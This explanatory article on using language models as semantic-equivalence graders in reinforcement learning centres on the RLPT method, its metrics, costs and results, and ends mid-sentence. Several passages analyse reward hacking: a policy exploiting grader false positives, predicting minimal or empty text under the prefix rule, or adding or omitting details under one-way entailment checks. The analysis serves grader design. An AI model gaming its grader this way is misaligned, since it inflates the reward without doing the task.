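# Language models as graders of semantic consistency: how reliable they are and how trained models exploit them

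## Why a language model is used to judge whether two texts match

In reinforcement learning, a language model produces text, a procedure scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make text like the high-scoring samples more likely. A few lines of code can score the answer to a sum or a multiple-choice question, but ordinary sentences are harder to score because the same thought can be worded in many ways. Several recent methods therefore use a second language model, which is given the new text and a known correct one and judges whether they mean the same thing. For example, *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced RLPT, in which a model predicts the next sentence of an ordinary document. The first model learns from all of the second model's judgments, including the wrong ones.

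Suppose the document is a town history and its real next sentence is *The factory closed in 1974 because the river flooded.* The prediction *Flooding on the river shut the plant in 1974* is a good paraphrase, while *The factory closed in 1947 because the river flooded* has the wrong year. A program that requires an exact match rejects both, so it cannot tell a correct paraphrase from an error. Any score that rises with word overlap does worse, because it ranks the sentence with the wrong year above the paraphrase. The wrong-year sentence shares eight of its nine words and six of its eight two-word sequences with the original, while the paraphrase shares only five words and two sequences.

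Scores based on word overlap can rank a sentence with the wrong meaning above a correct paraphrase. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with the reference *people like foreign cars*. BLEU, the most common overlap score in machine translation, scores *people like visiting places abroad* higher than *consumers prefer imported cars*. METEOR, a variant that also accepts word stems and synonyms, ranks them in the same wrong order. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019), a dataset of sentence pairs that look alike, includes an example where the words are identical but the meaning differs. *Flights from New York to Florida* and *Flights from Florida to New York* describe opposite journeys, while *Flights to Florida from NYC* paraphrases the first with slightly different vocabulary.

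### Policy, rollout, reward, reference

The language model being trained is called the policy. It receives a prompt, such as the opening of a document or an exam question, and samples an output, called a rollout. Sampling is random, so one prompt can yield many different rollouts. A second language model, the grader, compares each rollout with a reference, such as the document's real next sentence or the question's known answer. Papers also call the grader a generative reward model, a judge or a model-based verifier. The reward is the number a rollout earns, often 1 or 0.

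RLPT and many related methods train the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The algorithm samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and compares each rollout's reward with the group average, adjusting for how widely the rewards vary. The update makes rollouts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely, with a limit on how far it can move the policy. When all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, the policy learns nothing from the comparison. Because GRPO uses only the reward value, it reinforces a rollout that earned a 1 through a grader's mistake as much as one that deserved it.

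### Overlap and embedding scores as rewards

Training against a reference text is about ten years older than the current graders. Language models ordinarily learn to predict each word from the correct preceding words, but in use they have to continue from their own words, including any mistakes. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. To address it, Ranzato and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, let the model write a whole sequence and rewarded it only at the end, using BLEU or ROUGE-2 as the reward. BLEU measures what share of the output's word sequences, usually one to four words long, also occur in the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE-2 measures what share of the reference's two-word sequences occur in the output. Neither score has a gradient that ordinary training could follow, so they used reinforcement learning.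 They chose these scores because they also used them at test time, and noted that any other metric could be used instead.

In *BERT as a Teacher*, Schmidt and Hofmann (2020) objected to BLEU partly because it doesn't show how much credit to give each word. If the reward for each new word is the rise in BLEU it causes, then in a perfect copy of the reference the first word gets the entire reward and every later word gets zero. They replaced BLEU's counts with contextual embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, and words with similar uses have similar numbers. A contextual embedding also depends on the rest of the sentence. In their tests, the *bank* of a river and the *bank* that holds money had clearly different embeddings.

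BERTScore uses the same material to compare two sentences. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in one sentence, it finds the most similar token in the other, then averages the similarities of these best matches. It repeats this in the opposite direction and combines the two averages. This lets *imported* match *foreign*, so paraphrases no longer lose points just for using different words.

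O'Neill and Bollegala (2019), in *Transfer Reward Learning for Policy Gradient-Based Text Generation*, trained an image-captioning system on scores from a model that had learned from human ratings of sentence similarity. Its captions scored 6.97 points higher on one similarity measure and 10.48 points higher on another than those from the same kind of system trained on BLEU. Both measures compare embeddings and closely resemble the reward, so the gain is weak evidence that a person would find the captions more accurate. They ruled out larger BERT-type models because issuing rewards with them required too much computation, which is much less of a constraint now.

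Zhang, Kishore and colleagues ran a test similar to catching the wrong year in the factory sentence. They measured how often a metric scores a true paraphrase pair higher than a pair with different meanings, where chance gives 0.5. On ordinary pairs of questions from the website Quora, BLEU reached 0.707 and BERTScore 0.761. On the look-alike pairs from PAWS, BLEU fell to 0.527, barely above chance, and BERTScore to 0.685. The researchers describe BERTScore's drop as slight, but it still ranks the pairs wrongly in nearly a third of comparisons. Averaging is probably the reason, since a changed year is one poor match among many perfect ones and barely moves the average.

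A model can learn this distinction. Zhang, Baldridge and He fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, on the ordinary Quora pairs, and it got only 33% accuracy on the look-alikes because it had learned to treat high word overlap as a sign of paraphrase. Adding about 12,000 look-alike pairs to its training data raised the accuracy to 85%.

These tests all use fixed pairs of sentences. Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined what happens when a policy is trained on such scores in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. They ran GRPO with four rewards on open-ended requests, including questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 5.

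| Reward during training | Mean rating, 3-billion-parameter model | Mean rating, 1.5-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 3.59 | 3.21 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared word sequence, gaps allowed) | 3.37 | 2.62 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 2.47 |
| PrefBERT (learned scorer with a reference) | 3.98 | 3.74 |
| GRM-LLaMA-3B (learned scorer without a reference) | 3.99 | 3.79 |

Training on either similarity score made the policy worse. The drop was large for the smaller model, whose share of answers rated 4 or higher fell from 39% to under 9% with either score. GPT-4 rated the answers for quality, and a good answer to an open question need not say the same thing as the reference, so the experiment is weaker evidence about predicting a specific sentence. Human raters also found that the policies trained with GRM-LLaMA-3B wrote at length, which may have raised their ratings. Even so, training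 on a reward that merely correlates with quality can make a policy's answers worse.

Some researchers still pursue overlap rewards. *TensorBLEU* (2025) proposes a version of BLEU that runs on graphics processors, and argues that the use of overlap rewards was limited because computing BLEU for every batch was too slow. The results of Li, Chang and colleagues suggest that, for open-ended writing, these rewards have a more basic problem than speed.

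### Graders that write out a verdict

The learned scorers in the table output a number. A typical scalar reward model is a language model with an extra layer that turns a text into a single score. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people have marked the better one, so that the gap between the two scores predicts which answer people would choose. This training uses the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, and the resulting reward model is the usual source of reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

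A generative grader uses the language model as it is. The model receives an instruction and the texts, then writes its verdict, with or without reasoning first. The verdict can be as short as *Score: 1*. This looks like a scalar reward, but the grader writes it as text and a program then extracts the digit.

*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compared the scalar and generative designs on picking the better of two answers, starting from the same model with 8 billion parameters. Without special training or reasoning first, the generative version matched the preference labels 52.25% of the time, which is close to chance. Reasoning first raised this to 67.75%. The scalar model, which was trained on the preference data, reached roughly 73 to 74%, as did the best generative versions after they were trained on that data. On unfamiliar material, the trained generative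 models did clearly better than the scalar one.

An untrained generative grader did worse on familiar data, so writing out a verdict does not by itself make a grader accurate. Performance on unfamiliar data matters more for a method such as RLPT, which draws on web text about every subject. The evidence for that case is indirect, because the graders in Mahan and colleagues' experiments had no reference to compare with.

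Graders that write text and graders that output a number can both work with or without a reference. GRM-LLaMA-3B and PrefBERT both output a number, but GRM-LLaMA-3B is given only the prompt and the answer, while PrefBERT is given the answer and a reference. Among graders that write verdicts, the models of Mahan and colleagues have no reference and RLPT's grader has one. Comparing an answer with a reference is easier than working out what a good answer looks like, and it leaves less room for taste. However, the reference becomes the sole standard, so a sensible continuation of the town history gets no credit if the historian went on to write about something else.

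A generative grader is practical because its user can change the standard for a match by rewriting a sentence of the prompt. Li, Chang and colleagues trained PrefBERT on about 19,000 human-rated answers, and they would need new ratings to make it apply a different rule, such as accepting a prediction that covers only the beginning of the reference. However, generative grading takes computing time, since a language model has to process every rollout, and the grader may not apply the rule as the user intended.

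### Counting a grader's errors

Researchers test how well a grader does by comparing its verdicts with those of people or a more trusted model. In the example below, which uses invented counts, careful readers find 20 of 100 predictions equivalent to the reference.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the reference | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Different meaning | 8 | 72 | 80 |
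| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The 8 wrong predictions that the grader accepts are false positives, and the 2 correct ones that it rejects are false negatives. The false positive rate is the share of wrong predictions that it accepts, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Recall is the share of correct predictions that it accepts, 18 of 20, or 90%. Precision is the share of accepted predictions that are correct, 18 of 26, or 69%. (BERTScore has a precision and a recall of its own, but those describe how well tokens match and have nothing to do with verdicts.)

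Almost a third of all rewards in this example go to wrong predictions, even though the false positive rate is only 10%. The share rises when the task is harder. Suppose the same grader, which accepts 90% of correct predictions and 10% of wrong ones, is used on harder text where only 50 predictions in 1,000 are correct. It accepts 45 correct predictions and 95 wrong ones, so precision drops to 32%. Precision measured on one set of texts therefore does not carry over to another on which the policy succeeds more or less often.

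Plain agreement can mislead in a similar way. The grader in the table agrees with the readers on 90 predictions out of 100, but a grader that rejected everything would agree on 80. PAWS has the same property: only 31% of its Quora pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "different" would be right 69% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It asks how much agreement two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their usual proportion of yes and no, then measures how far the real agreement exceeds it:

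κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The readers say yes to 20% of the predictions and the grader to 26%. By chance, they would both say yes 5.2% of the time and both say no 59.2% of the time, so they would agree 64.4% of the time. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.644) / (1 − 0.644), or about 0.72. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the grader that rejects everything.

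All these measures treat the predictions as a fixed sample, but during training the policy changes what it writes in response to the grader's verdicts. It can then raise its reward by exploiting the grader's errors instead of doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. If the eight false positives in the table shared a trait, such as vague wording, training could make that trait increasingly common, and the reward would rise while the predictions got no closer to the real text.

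## How a predicted sentence is turned into a reward

RLPT makes its training exercises by hiding a sentence of an ordinary document, so nobody has to write questions or mark answers. Li and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, released the method in September 2025 and presented a revised version at the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in July 2026. The revision has one prediction task instead of two and gives more detail about the data and the grader.

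### From a web page to a training example

For the ACL version, Li and colleagues collected public web text, including Wikipedia, scientific writing and forum threads. They removed near-duplicate documents, masked personal information, filtered out harmful content and deleted material that overlapped with their benchmarks. Without the last step, a policy could do well on a benchmark only because the questions were in its training data. They then sampled one billion tokens from the remaining text.

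The researchers split this text into 23 million sentences with NLTK, a standard language-processing toolkit. They dropped sentences shorter than 16 tokens or longer than 256, along with any that had more than 2,048 tokens of text before them, which left 9 million. Each remaining sentence is a prediction target, and the text before it in the document goes into the prompt. They also tried using a language model to divide documents into reasoning steps instead of sentences, but saw no clear improvement.

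A model fresh from pre-training continues text and often ignores instructions, so it can't do the exercise reliably. RLPT therefore begins with a cold start, which is supervised training on instructions paired with good responses. The ACL version used 100,000 of Tencent's internal examples and went through them twice. On some models, this stage raises benchmark scores far more than the reinforcement learning that follows, which matters when interpreting the results.

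### The prediction and the verdict

Li and colleagues print one complete exercise, taken from a web page of solutions to mathematics problems. A class is asked how many legs a hen, six dogs and seven palpigrades (tiny relatives of spiders) have altogether. Alex answers 46, Ben 52, Cecilia 66, Dora 78 and Edith 82. The solution lets *x* stand for the number of legs on one palpigrade and writes the total as 2 + 6·4 + 7*x* = 7(*x* + 3) + 5, so the total leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. The context ends there. In the real next sentence, the author observes that 82 is the only one of the five answers with that remainder and concludes that only Edith can be right.

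The policy receives the context and an instruction to predict the next most probable sentence. It must reason step by step, then put only the predicted sentence between answer tags. In the printed example, a trained 8-billion-parameter model works out the five remainders as 4, 3, 3, 1 and 5. It then predicts that *only Edith's answer (82) satisfies this condition*, adds that 82 leaves a remainder of 5, and concludes that she is right.

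A program extracts the prediction from between the tags. The grader receives this prediction and the reference, which consists of the hidden sentence and some of the text that follows it, but not the reasoning or the preceding context. The reward therefore depends only on whether the prediction matches the reference, however good or bad the reasoning behind it was.

The missing context matters even in this simple example. *This condition* refers to the remainder of 5, which appears before the cut, and the grader can work that out only because the reference happens to repeat it. Other references may not repeat what the grader needs. If the reference reads *She sold it the following spring* and the prediction reads *Maria sold the farm in 1952*, a grader without the earlier paragraphs cannot know whether the two agree. But a grader that sees no context also has less reason to accept a sentence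 merely because it would continue the document sensibly. Li and colleagues do not discuss the choice to withhold context.

The grader is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that uses 5.1 billion of its parameters at a time, set to low reasoning effort. It is instructed to decide whether the prediction has the same meaning as the beginning of the reference, possibly in different words, and to write *Score: 1* or *Score: 0* with no explanation. The paper doesn't report a score for the palpigrade prediction. Most readers would probably accept it, but a strict grader using the ACL version's prompt could object that it leaves out the list of five numbers.

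In the 2025 prompt, Li and colleagues required exactly the same meaning but allowed different wording. In the ACL prompt, they add that the prediction must preserve all specifics *rather than simplifying or summarizing the content*. They give no reason for the addition and do not compare the two prompts. They may have seen vague predictions earn rewards, but they do not report this in either version.

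### The objective

The reward for a rollout *o* depends on the verdict alone. Writing *ŝ* for the extracted prediction and *s*₍≥*i*₎ for the real text from the hidden sentence onwards:

*r*(*o*, *s*₍≥*i*₎) = 1 if the grader accepts *ŝ* as a match for the beginning of *s*₍≥*i*₎, and 0 otherwise

Training adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, to maximize the expected value of this reward over documents and rollouts:

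*J*(θ) = E[*r*(*o*, *s*₍≥*i*₎)]

Because the reward is always 0 or 1, its expected value is the probability that the grader accepts a rollout.

The policy writes eight rollouts for each prompt. In its usual form, GRPO weights each rollout by its reward minus the group average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the grader accepts four of the eight, each accepted rollout gets a weight of +1 and each rejected one gets −1. If it accepts only one, as can happen with a hard sentence, that rollout gets about +2.6, the largest positive weight possible, and the other seven get about −0.4 each.

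Each training step in the ACL version uses 1,024 prompts and produces 8,192 grader verdicts. The full run of 512 steps produces about 4.2 million verdicts but covers only 6% of the training examples.

The 2025 objective trains the policy to predict the next sentence and, through a second term, to fill a gap in the middle of a document using the text before the gap and the sentence after it. Li and colleagues compared this second exercise to masked language modeling, which was used to train BERT, and expected it to help with tasks such as code completion. They alternated the two exercises and gave the fill-in term a weight between 0 and 1 so that it counted for less. The ACL version drops the fill-in exercise without explanation. Neither version tests the exercises separately, so it isn't clear how much the fill-in exercise contributed to the earlier results.

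| | September 2025 | ACL 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence to predict | The next one, or one missing from the middle | The next one |
| Training text | Web text plus curated questions and answers for mathematics | One billion tokens sampled from web text |
| Rule for paraphrases | Same meaning, any wording | Same meaning, any wording, no simplifying or summarizing |
| Models trained | Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base, Llama-3.2-3B-Base | Qwen3-1.7B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
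| Main comparison | The cold-start checkpoint | Next-token training on the same text |

### Why the strict reward gave way to the prefix reward

Li and colleagues first used a strict reward, which required the prediction to mean exactly the same as the next sentence. But one sentence may contain a single formula and another the whole solution to a subproblem, and the policy has no way to predict where the author will end a sentence. Suppose the town history continues *The factory closed in 1974 because the river flooded. Most of its workers moved to the coast.* If the policy correctly predicts both facts in one sentence, the strict reward still gives it 0 because the prediction contains more than the next sentence.

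The 2025 version describes the problem as numerous *false positives*. This is probably a slip, because a rule that rejects good predictions produces false negatives. The ACL version drops the phrase and explains more broadly that exact equivalence is hard to achieve because several next sentences are often plausible, and they may convey more or less than the real one.

With the prefix reward, the grader sees several sentences of the real continuation, and the reward is 1 if the prediction matches the opening part, however long that part is. Li and colleagues took the idea from Reinforcement Pre-Training (RPT), a method that rewards predictions of the next token. The combined sentence about the factory and its workers receives a reward of 1 under this rule. A prediction that covers only the first half of the next sentence would too, which may give the policy an incentive to predict as little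 as possible. Neither version specifies how many sentences the grader sees.

Li and colleagues compared the two rules by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each for 512 steps. With the prefix reward, the average training reward was higher, fewer groups had all eight rollouts rejected, and the average benchmark score was better. The earlier version had already reported longer responses and better mathematics results with the prefix reward.

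Two of the three curves, the training reward and the number of all-wrong groups, are weak evidence for the new prefix rule. A paraphrase of exactly the next sentence is also a paraphrase of the opening of the continuation, so a consistent grader accepts under the prefix rule everything it would accept under the strict one. The training reward would therefore rise, and the number of all-wrong groups fall, even if the policy had not changed. The benchmark score does not depend on the rule, and it favors the prefix reward. The difference is modest, however, because the scores under both rules lie within a range of about 2.5 points, and the researchers do not report repeated runs.

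The all-wrong curve is more useful as a measure of wasted computation. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), which examines judges for open-ended tasks, tracks a similar quantity, the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward. GRPO gets no learning signal from such groups. In the RLPT experiment, all-wrong groups make up roughly 70% or more of the total throughout training, even with the prefix reward. The policy still writes eight reasoned predictions for each of these prompts, and the grader still checks them all.

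Together, the curves also suggest that the policy learns mostly from a minority of predictable sentences. The average reward in this experiment stays at roughly 0.10 or below. If every sentence were equally hard to predict, an average of 0.10 would mean that all eight predictions were wrong in 0.9⁸, or 43%, of groups. The actual share is much higher, so the successes must be concentrated on a minority of sentences. The palpigrade solution is a good candidate because its last step follows almost mechanically from the previous one, which is rarely true of a historian's next remark about a town. In their limitations section, Li and colleagues note that much web text offers little to reason about and propose selecting the more useful parts before training.

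### How large the gain is

Li and colleagues tested the trained models on eight benchmarks of general knowledge, science and mathematics. These benchmarks show whether training a model to predict sentences also helps it answer exam questions, but they don't measure how well it predicts sentences. The table gives average scores. Next-token training and RLPT both start from the cold-start checkpoint.

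| Model | Original | After cold start | Then next-token training | Then RLPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 29.21 | 40.03 | 38.45 | 42.59 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.87 | 58.70 | 56.89 | 61.47 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 34.16 | 33.41 | 31.32 | 35.92 |

On Qwen3-8B-Base, RLPT finishes 18.60 points above the original model, 4.58 above next-token training and 2.77 above the cold-start checkpoint. Most of the 18.60-point gain comes from the cold start. The abstract highlights the gain of 4.6 points over next-token training, which is a sensible control because it tests whether the model would have improved just by reading the same text. But next-token training lowered the scores of all three models. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the score fell 1.81 points below the cold-start checkpoint, and that drop accounts for about 40% of RLPT's lead over next-token training.

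The researchers attribute this damage to catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material weakens earlier skills. The order of training may have made it worse. The models learned to follow instructions and were then trained again on raw web text, whereas developers usually teach instruction-following last. The smaller gain, between 2.5 and 2.8 points on each of the three models, is the relevant one for someone who already has the cold-start checkpoint and is deciding whether to run RLPT.

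That gain is fairly consistent. On Qwen3-8B-Base, scores rose on all eight benchmarks compared with the cold start, but AMC23, a set of mathematics competition problems, accounts for almost a third of the average improvement. Its score rose from 61.56 to 68.75. The paper gives no margins of error.

Most of the advantage remains after further training. Li and colleagues trained each checkpoint on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Qwen3-8B-Base then scored 64.14 starting from RLPT, 61.90 from the cold start and 60.79 from next-token training. RLPT's margin over the cold start was between 2.2 and 2.4 points for all three models. Individual results varied, and on AIME25, a harder mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B-Base scored higher from the cold start (24.17) than from RLPT (21.25).

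The 2025 version compared RLPT with the cold start from the outset and had no next-token control. Li and colleagues reported that Qwen3-4B-Base's scores rose from 31.3 to 39.4 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 20.6 to 27.2 on AIME24. Llama-3.2-3B-Base stayed at 59.4 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Some of the improvement in mathematics may come from the curated questions and answers in that version's training data rather than from ordinary web text.

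### What it costs

One pass through the training data on Qwen3-1.7B-Base takes 51 GPU hours with next-token training and 26,126 with RLPT, about 512 times as many. In next-token training, the model processes each document once and learns from every token. In RLPT, the policy writes eight responses with reasoning for each sentence, a second language model reads all eight predictions, and most of these groups of eight produce no update. Li and colleagues call this compute requirement a fundamental limitation.

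The researchers ran RLPT on only 6% of the data. If compute is spread evenly over the data, that took about 1,500 GPU hours, some 30 times as many as the next-token run that it beat. They therefore also compared the methods at equal compute, with budgets of up to about 200 GPU hours, and RLPT again did better. At the same rate, 200 GPU hours is enough for fewer than 70 steps of RLPT. The researchers again attribute the result to forgetting in the next-token run. It shows that a little RLPT is better for these models than a lot of next-token training that makes them worse. RLPT has not been tested against another good use of the same 200 hours, such as a longer cold start.

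### Swapping in a weaker grader

RLPT would be less practical if it needed a large grader, which takes more compute to run. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with each of three graders for 128 steps, a quarter of the full run.

| Grader | Average benchmark score | Gain over cold start (40.03) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.08 | 1.05 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 41.49 | 1.46 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 41.69 | 1.66 |

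The researchers conclude that RLPT does not critically depend on a strong grader. The scores fit this for short training, since the weakest result is only 0.61 points below the best. But they cover about 1.5% of the training examples, and a policy may need longer training to learn to exploit a grader's weaknesses. The full run with gpt-oss-120b reached 42.59, and there is no matching figure for the small graders.

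The test also does not measure the graders' accuracy, because the researchers did not compare their verdicts with those of people or of a more trusted model. The small graders may therefore have accepted many wrong predictions without much effect on the exam scores. A policy could learn useful habits of reasoning from a noisy reward, or benefit just from writing out its reasoning thousands of times. A run with random rewards would help separate these explanations, but neither version includes one. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the grader may leave RLPT open to reward hacking, but they do not measure whether it happened.

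### Later systems that grade predicted text

No independent group appears to have published a reproduction of RLPT. Later papers mostly cite it as one of several related methods. *From $P(y|x)$ to $P(y)$* (2026), for instance, describes these methods as turning raw text into a *pseudo-reward* and as an effective warm-up for later reinforcement learning. Some of these methods need no grader, such as *RLP* (2025), which rewards reasoning that makes the real next token more probable.

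The closest successor is *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, from Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta (2026). They used gpt-oss-120b to insert short passages of reasoning into web documents and trained a policy to imitate the result. They then split other documents in two and had the policy reason and write the second part. As in RLPT, a language model (here gpt-oss-120b) compared the prediction with the real text and gave a reward of 1 or 0, and the reward formula leaves out the preceding context. The split comes after a fixed number of tokens, so the policy has to match the rest of the passage instead of a single sentence.

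Llama-3-8B averaged 0.222 on five reasoning benchmarks after imitation alone, and 0.339 after 5,000 further steps of reinforcement learning. The gap narrowed after both models also trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers, with the imitation-only model scoring 0.348 and the other 0.384. These results support the idea that graded prediction can improve reasoning. But the policy had first learned to imitate thoughts written by the same model that later graded it, so they aren't a clean test of the grader.

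The choice of baseline matters even more in their experiment on Qwen3-8B-Base. Imitating the inserted thoughts lowered the mean of the five benchmark scores from 0.590 to 0.429, and 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning then brought it to 0.595. Measured from the imitation checkpoint, graded prediction added almost 17 percentage points. Measured from the original model, the whole procedure added half a point. (The averages printed in the paper's table are lower and do not match its own five scores, so these means use the scores.)

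In a separate experiment by Tan and colleagues, the strength of the judge made more difference than it did for RLPT. The policy wrote continuations of 128 tokens, and a judge picked the better of two without comparing them with the real text. After training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the policy's continuations beat the original model's in 84.3% of comparisons. After training with a specially trained 8-billion-parameter judge, they won 72.1%. But gpt-oss-120b also decided these final comparisons, using the same prompt, which favors the policy trained on its preferences. On standard benchmarks that do not use a judge, the gap was only 1.5 points, 51.1 against 49.6. Choosing the better of two texts is a different task from checking for equivalence, so the result doesn't settle whether RLPT needs a strong grader.

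Other systems keep one part of RLPT's design and change the rest. In *ExpRL* (2026), a judge compares the policy's reasoning, either as a whole or one step at a time, with a reference solution to a problem. The judge is told to verify the reasoning without filling in missing steps or correcting mistakes. ExpRL therefore grades reasoning, which RLPT's grader is not given, but it requires problems with written solutions and can't use ordinary text as RLPT does.

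*MMRPT* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the prefix rule but does not use a language model as grader. The policy looks at an image and fills in a word or phrase missing from the caption. A program gives the reward if the answer is identical to the missing text or exactly matches its first tokens. This check takes little compute, requires no judgement, and suits short descriptions of visible things. Scores on seven image-understanding benchmarks rose, mostly by about one percentage point or less. However, the program rejects every paraphrase and gives the same reward for the first token of a long phrase as for the whole phrase.

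## What counts as the same meaning, and how wording changes the verdict

A grader that accepts paraphrases needs a rule for which differences matter. In both versions of the RLPT prompt, the grader must decide whether the prediction expresses *exactly the same semantic content* as the opening of the reference, but neither version defines the phrase. Other researchers' definitions would produce different verdicts on the same prediction. Even under a fixed definition, rewording the prediction or the instructions may change the grader's verdict.

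### Entailment in one direction and in both

Text A entails text B if B must be true whenever A is true. *The factory closed in March 1974* entails *The factory closed in 1974*, but not the other way round, because the factory could have closed in June. Two texts are equivalent if each entails the other. Writing ⊨ for "entails" and ≡ for "is equivalent to":

A ≡ B if A ⊨ B and B ⊨ A

Everyday language rarely allows proofs of this kind, so in practice the question is whether a reasonable reader who accepts A would also accept B.

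Equivalence is stricter than several relations that resemble it. One-way entailment allows one text to contain more than the other. Topical similarity only requires that the texts concern the same things. A text is a plausible continuation if it could sensibly come next in the document, whatever the author really wrote. The table applies each standard to six predictions. The reference is *The factory closed in 1974 because the river flooded*, and the real text continues *Most of its workers moved to the coast.*

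| Prediction | Reference entails it | It entails the reference | Equivalent | Same topic | Plausible continuation | Matches an opening of the real text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase: *Flooding on the river shut the plant in 1974* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Summary: *The factory closed in 1974* | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Added detail: *The factory closed in March 1974 because the river flooded* | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
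| Negation: *The factory did not close in 1974, although the river flooded* | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Changed number: *The factory closed in 1947 because the river flooded* | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Different continuation: *The council built a new bridge the following year* | No | No | No | Loosely | Yes | No |

Only the paraphrase is equivalent to the reference. All six are plausible continuations if nothing earlier in the document rules them out, so a grader that starts judging plausibility instead would reward them all. A grader that judged by topic would accept the negation and the wrong year.

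A grader that checks entailment in only one direction can be exploited. If it checks only that the reference entails the prediction, the policy can leave out details it is likely to get wrong, and in the extreme case *Something happened* would pass. If it checks only that the prediction entails the reference, the policy can add invented details without penalty.

The summary is a special case because it consists of the first five words of the reference. The prefix reward therefore accepts it, while the strict reward rejects it for leaving out the reason for the closure. Both rewards reject a summary that drops something from the middle, such as *The factory closed because the river flooded*, because any opening of the reference that includes the flood also includes the year.

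### Definitions that researchers use

Even the paraphrase in the table is equivalent only if the reader knows that *the plant* is the factory. Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022) included this dependence on context in their definition of equivalence in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, which studied answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. By their definition, an answer can replace the reference if, given the question and the passage, it contains at least the same relevant information and adds no misleading information or excessive detail.

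This definition is deliberately asymmetric because an answer can improve on the reference. For a question about acquired causes of immunodeficiency, raters accepted *HIV/AIDS, or the use of immunosuppressive medication* although the reference was only *HIV/AIDS*. The prefix reward would give credit for such an addition only if the author mentioned it next.

The question and the passage can also make different words equivalent. *Secondary school* can stand for *secondary school teachers* when the question is about which type of teacher is retiring. In one example, *Queen Bees* matches *women* only because the passage uses the term as a metaphor. RLPT's grader doesn't receive the preceding context, so it would lack the information needed to judge cases like these.

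People can apply such a definition consistently when they have the context. Bulian and colleagues collected more than 23,000 ratings, and two randomly chosen ratings of the same example agreed 92% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement, was 0.84.

Recent prompts for language-model graders define equivalence in several ways, and some of these definitions are internally inconsistent. The prompt in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) requires two questions to entail each other, but it also allows new information that is important and does not contradict the original question. These rules conflict because the original question would not entail a version with new information.

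*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), which also compares questions, counts two texts as equivalent if one could replace the other in the same context, with the same assumptions and sentiment. This test is stricter than comparing the stated facts. *The factory finally closed in 1974 because the river flooded* reports the same events as the reference, but *finally* suggests that people had been expecting the closure.

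*FactCorrector* (2026) compares statements with a reference and gives the grader worked examples. In one, *She bought a car yesterday* does not match *She bought a red car yesterday* because it omits the color. In another, *A cat is lying on a mat* matches *The cat is sleeping on the mat*, although a cat can lie on a mat awake. The examples therefore give mixed guidance on omitted details, a common difference between a prediction and the real text.

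People also often see similarity in meaning as a matter of degree, which makes yes-or-no verdicts harder to check. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to decide whether sentences had the same meaning, and tested it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent). Comparing a yes-or-no verdict with these ratings requires a cutoff, so the researchers tried several. The same verdict on a pair rated 4 can count as correct under one cutoff and as an error under another.

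### What the prefix rule leaves open

The prefix reward adds another decision to the grader's task, because the grader must also choose which part of the reference to compare. Let *c* be the real continuation and *c*[1:*k*] its first *k* words. The prediction *p* is prefix-equivalent to *c* if

*p* ≡ *c*[1:*k*] for some *k*

The strict reward fixes *k* at the end of the next sentence, while the prefix reward accepts any *k* that works.

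RLPT took this rule from RPT, in which Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) defined it for exact text. There, a program compares the prediction with the real continuation byte by byte. Writing *y* for the prediction, *x* for the real continuation and *l* for the prediction's length in bytes:

*r* = 1 if *y* = *x*[1:*l*] and *l* ∈ *L*, and 0 otherwise

*L* is the set of lengths at which a token of the real text ends. The shortest is the length of the first token, so an empty prediction earns nothing. The match also ends at a definite point, *l* bytes into the text. RLPT replaces the byte comparison with a judgment about meaning, and its prompt sets no minimum length and gives no way to find where the match ends.

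Read literally, the RLPT rule accepts an empty prediction, because the empty text is a prefix of every text. The ACL version's ban on simplifying or summarizing still allows this, since an empty opening has no details to preserve. Li and colleagues describe a 16-token minimum for the hidden sentences but none for the predictions. In practice a grader may reject a blank prediction, although graders of exam answers sometimes accept outputs without content.

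A short opening is also easier to match than a full sentence. Suppose the author gives the details *d*₁, *d*₂, …, *d*ₘ in that order. The chance that the policy gets the first *k* of them right is

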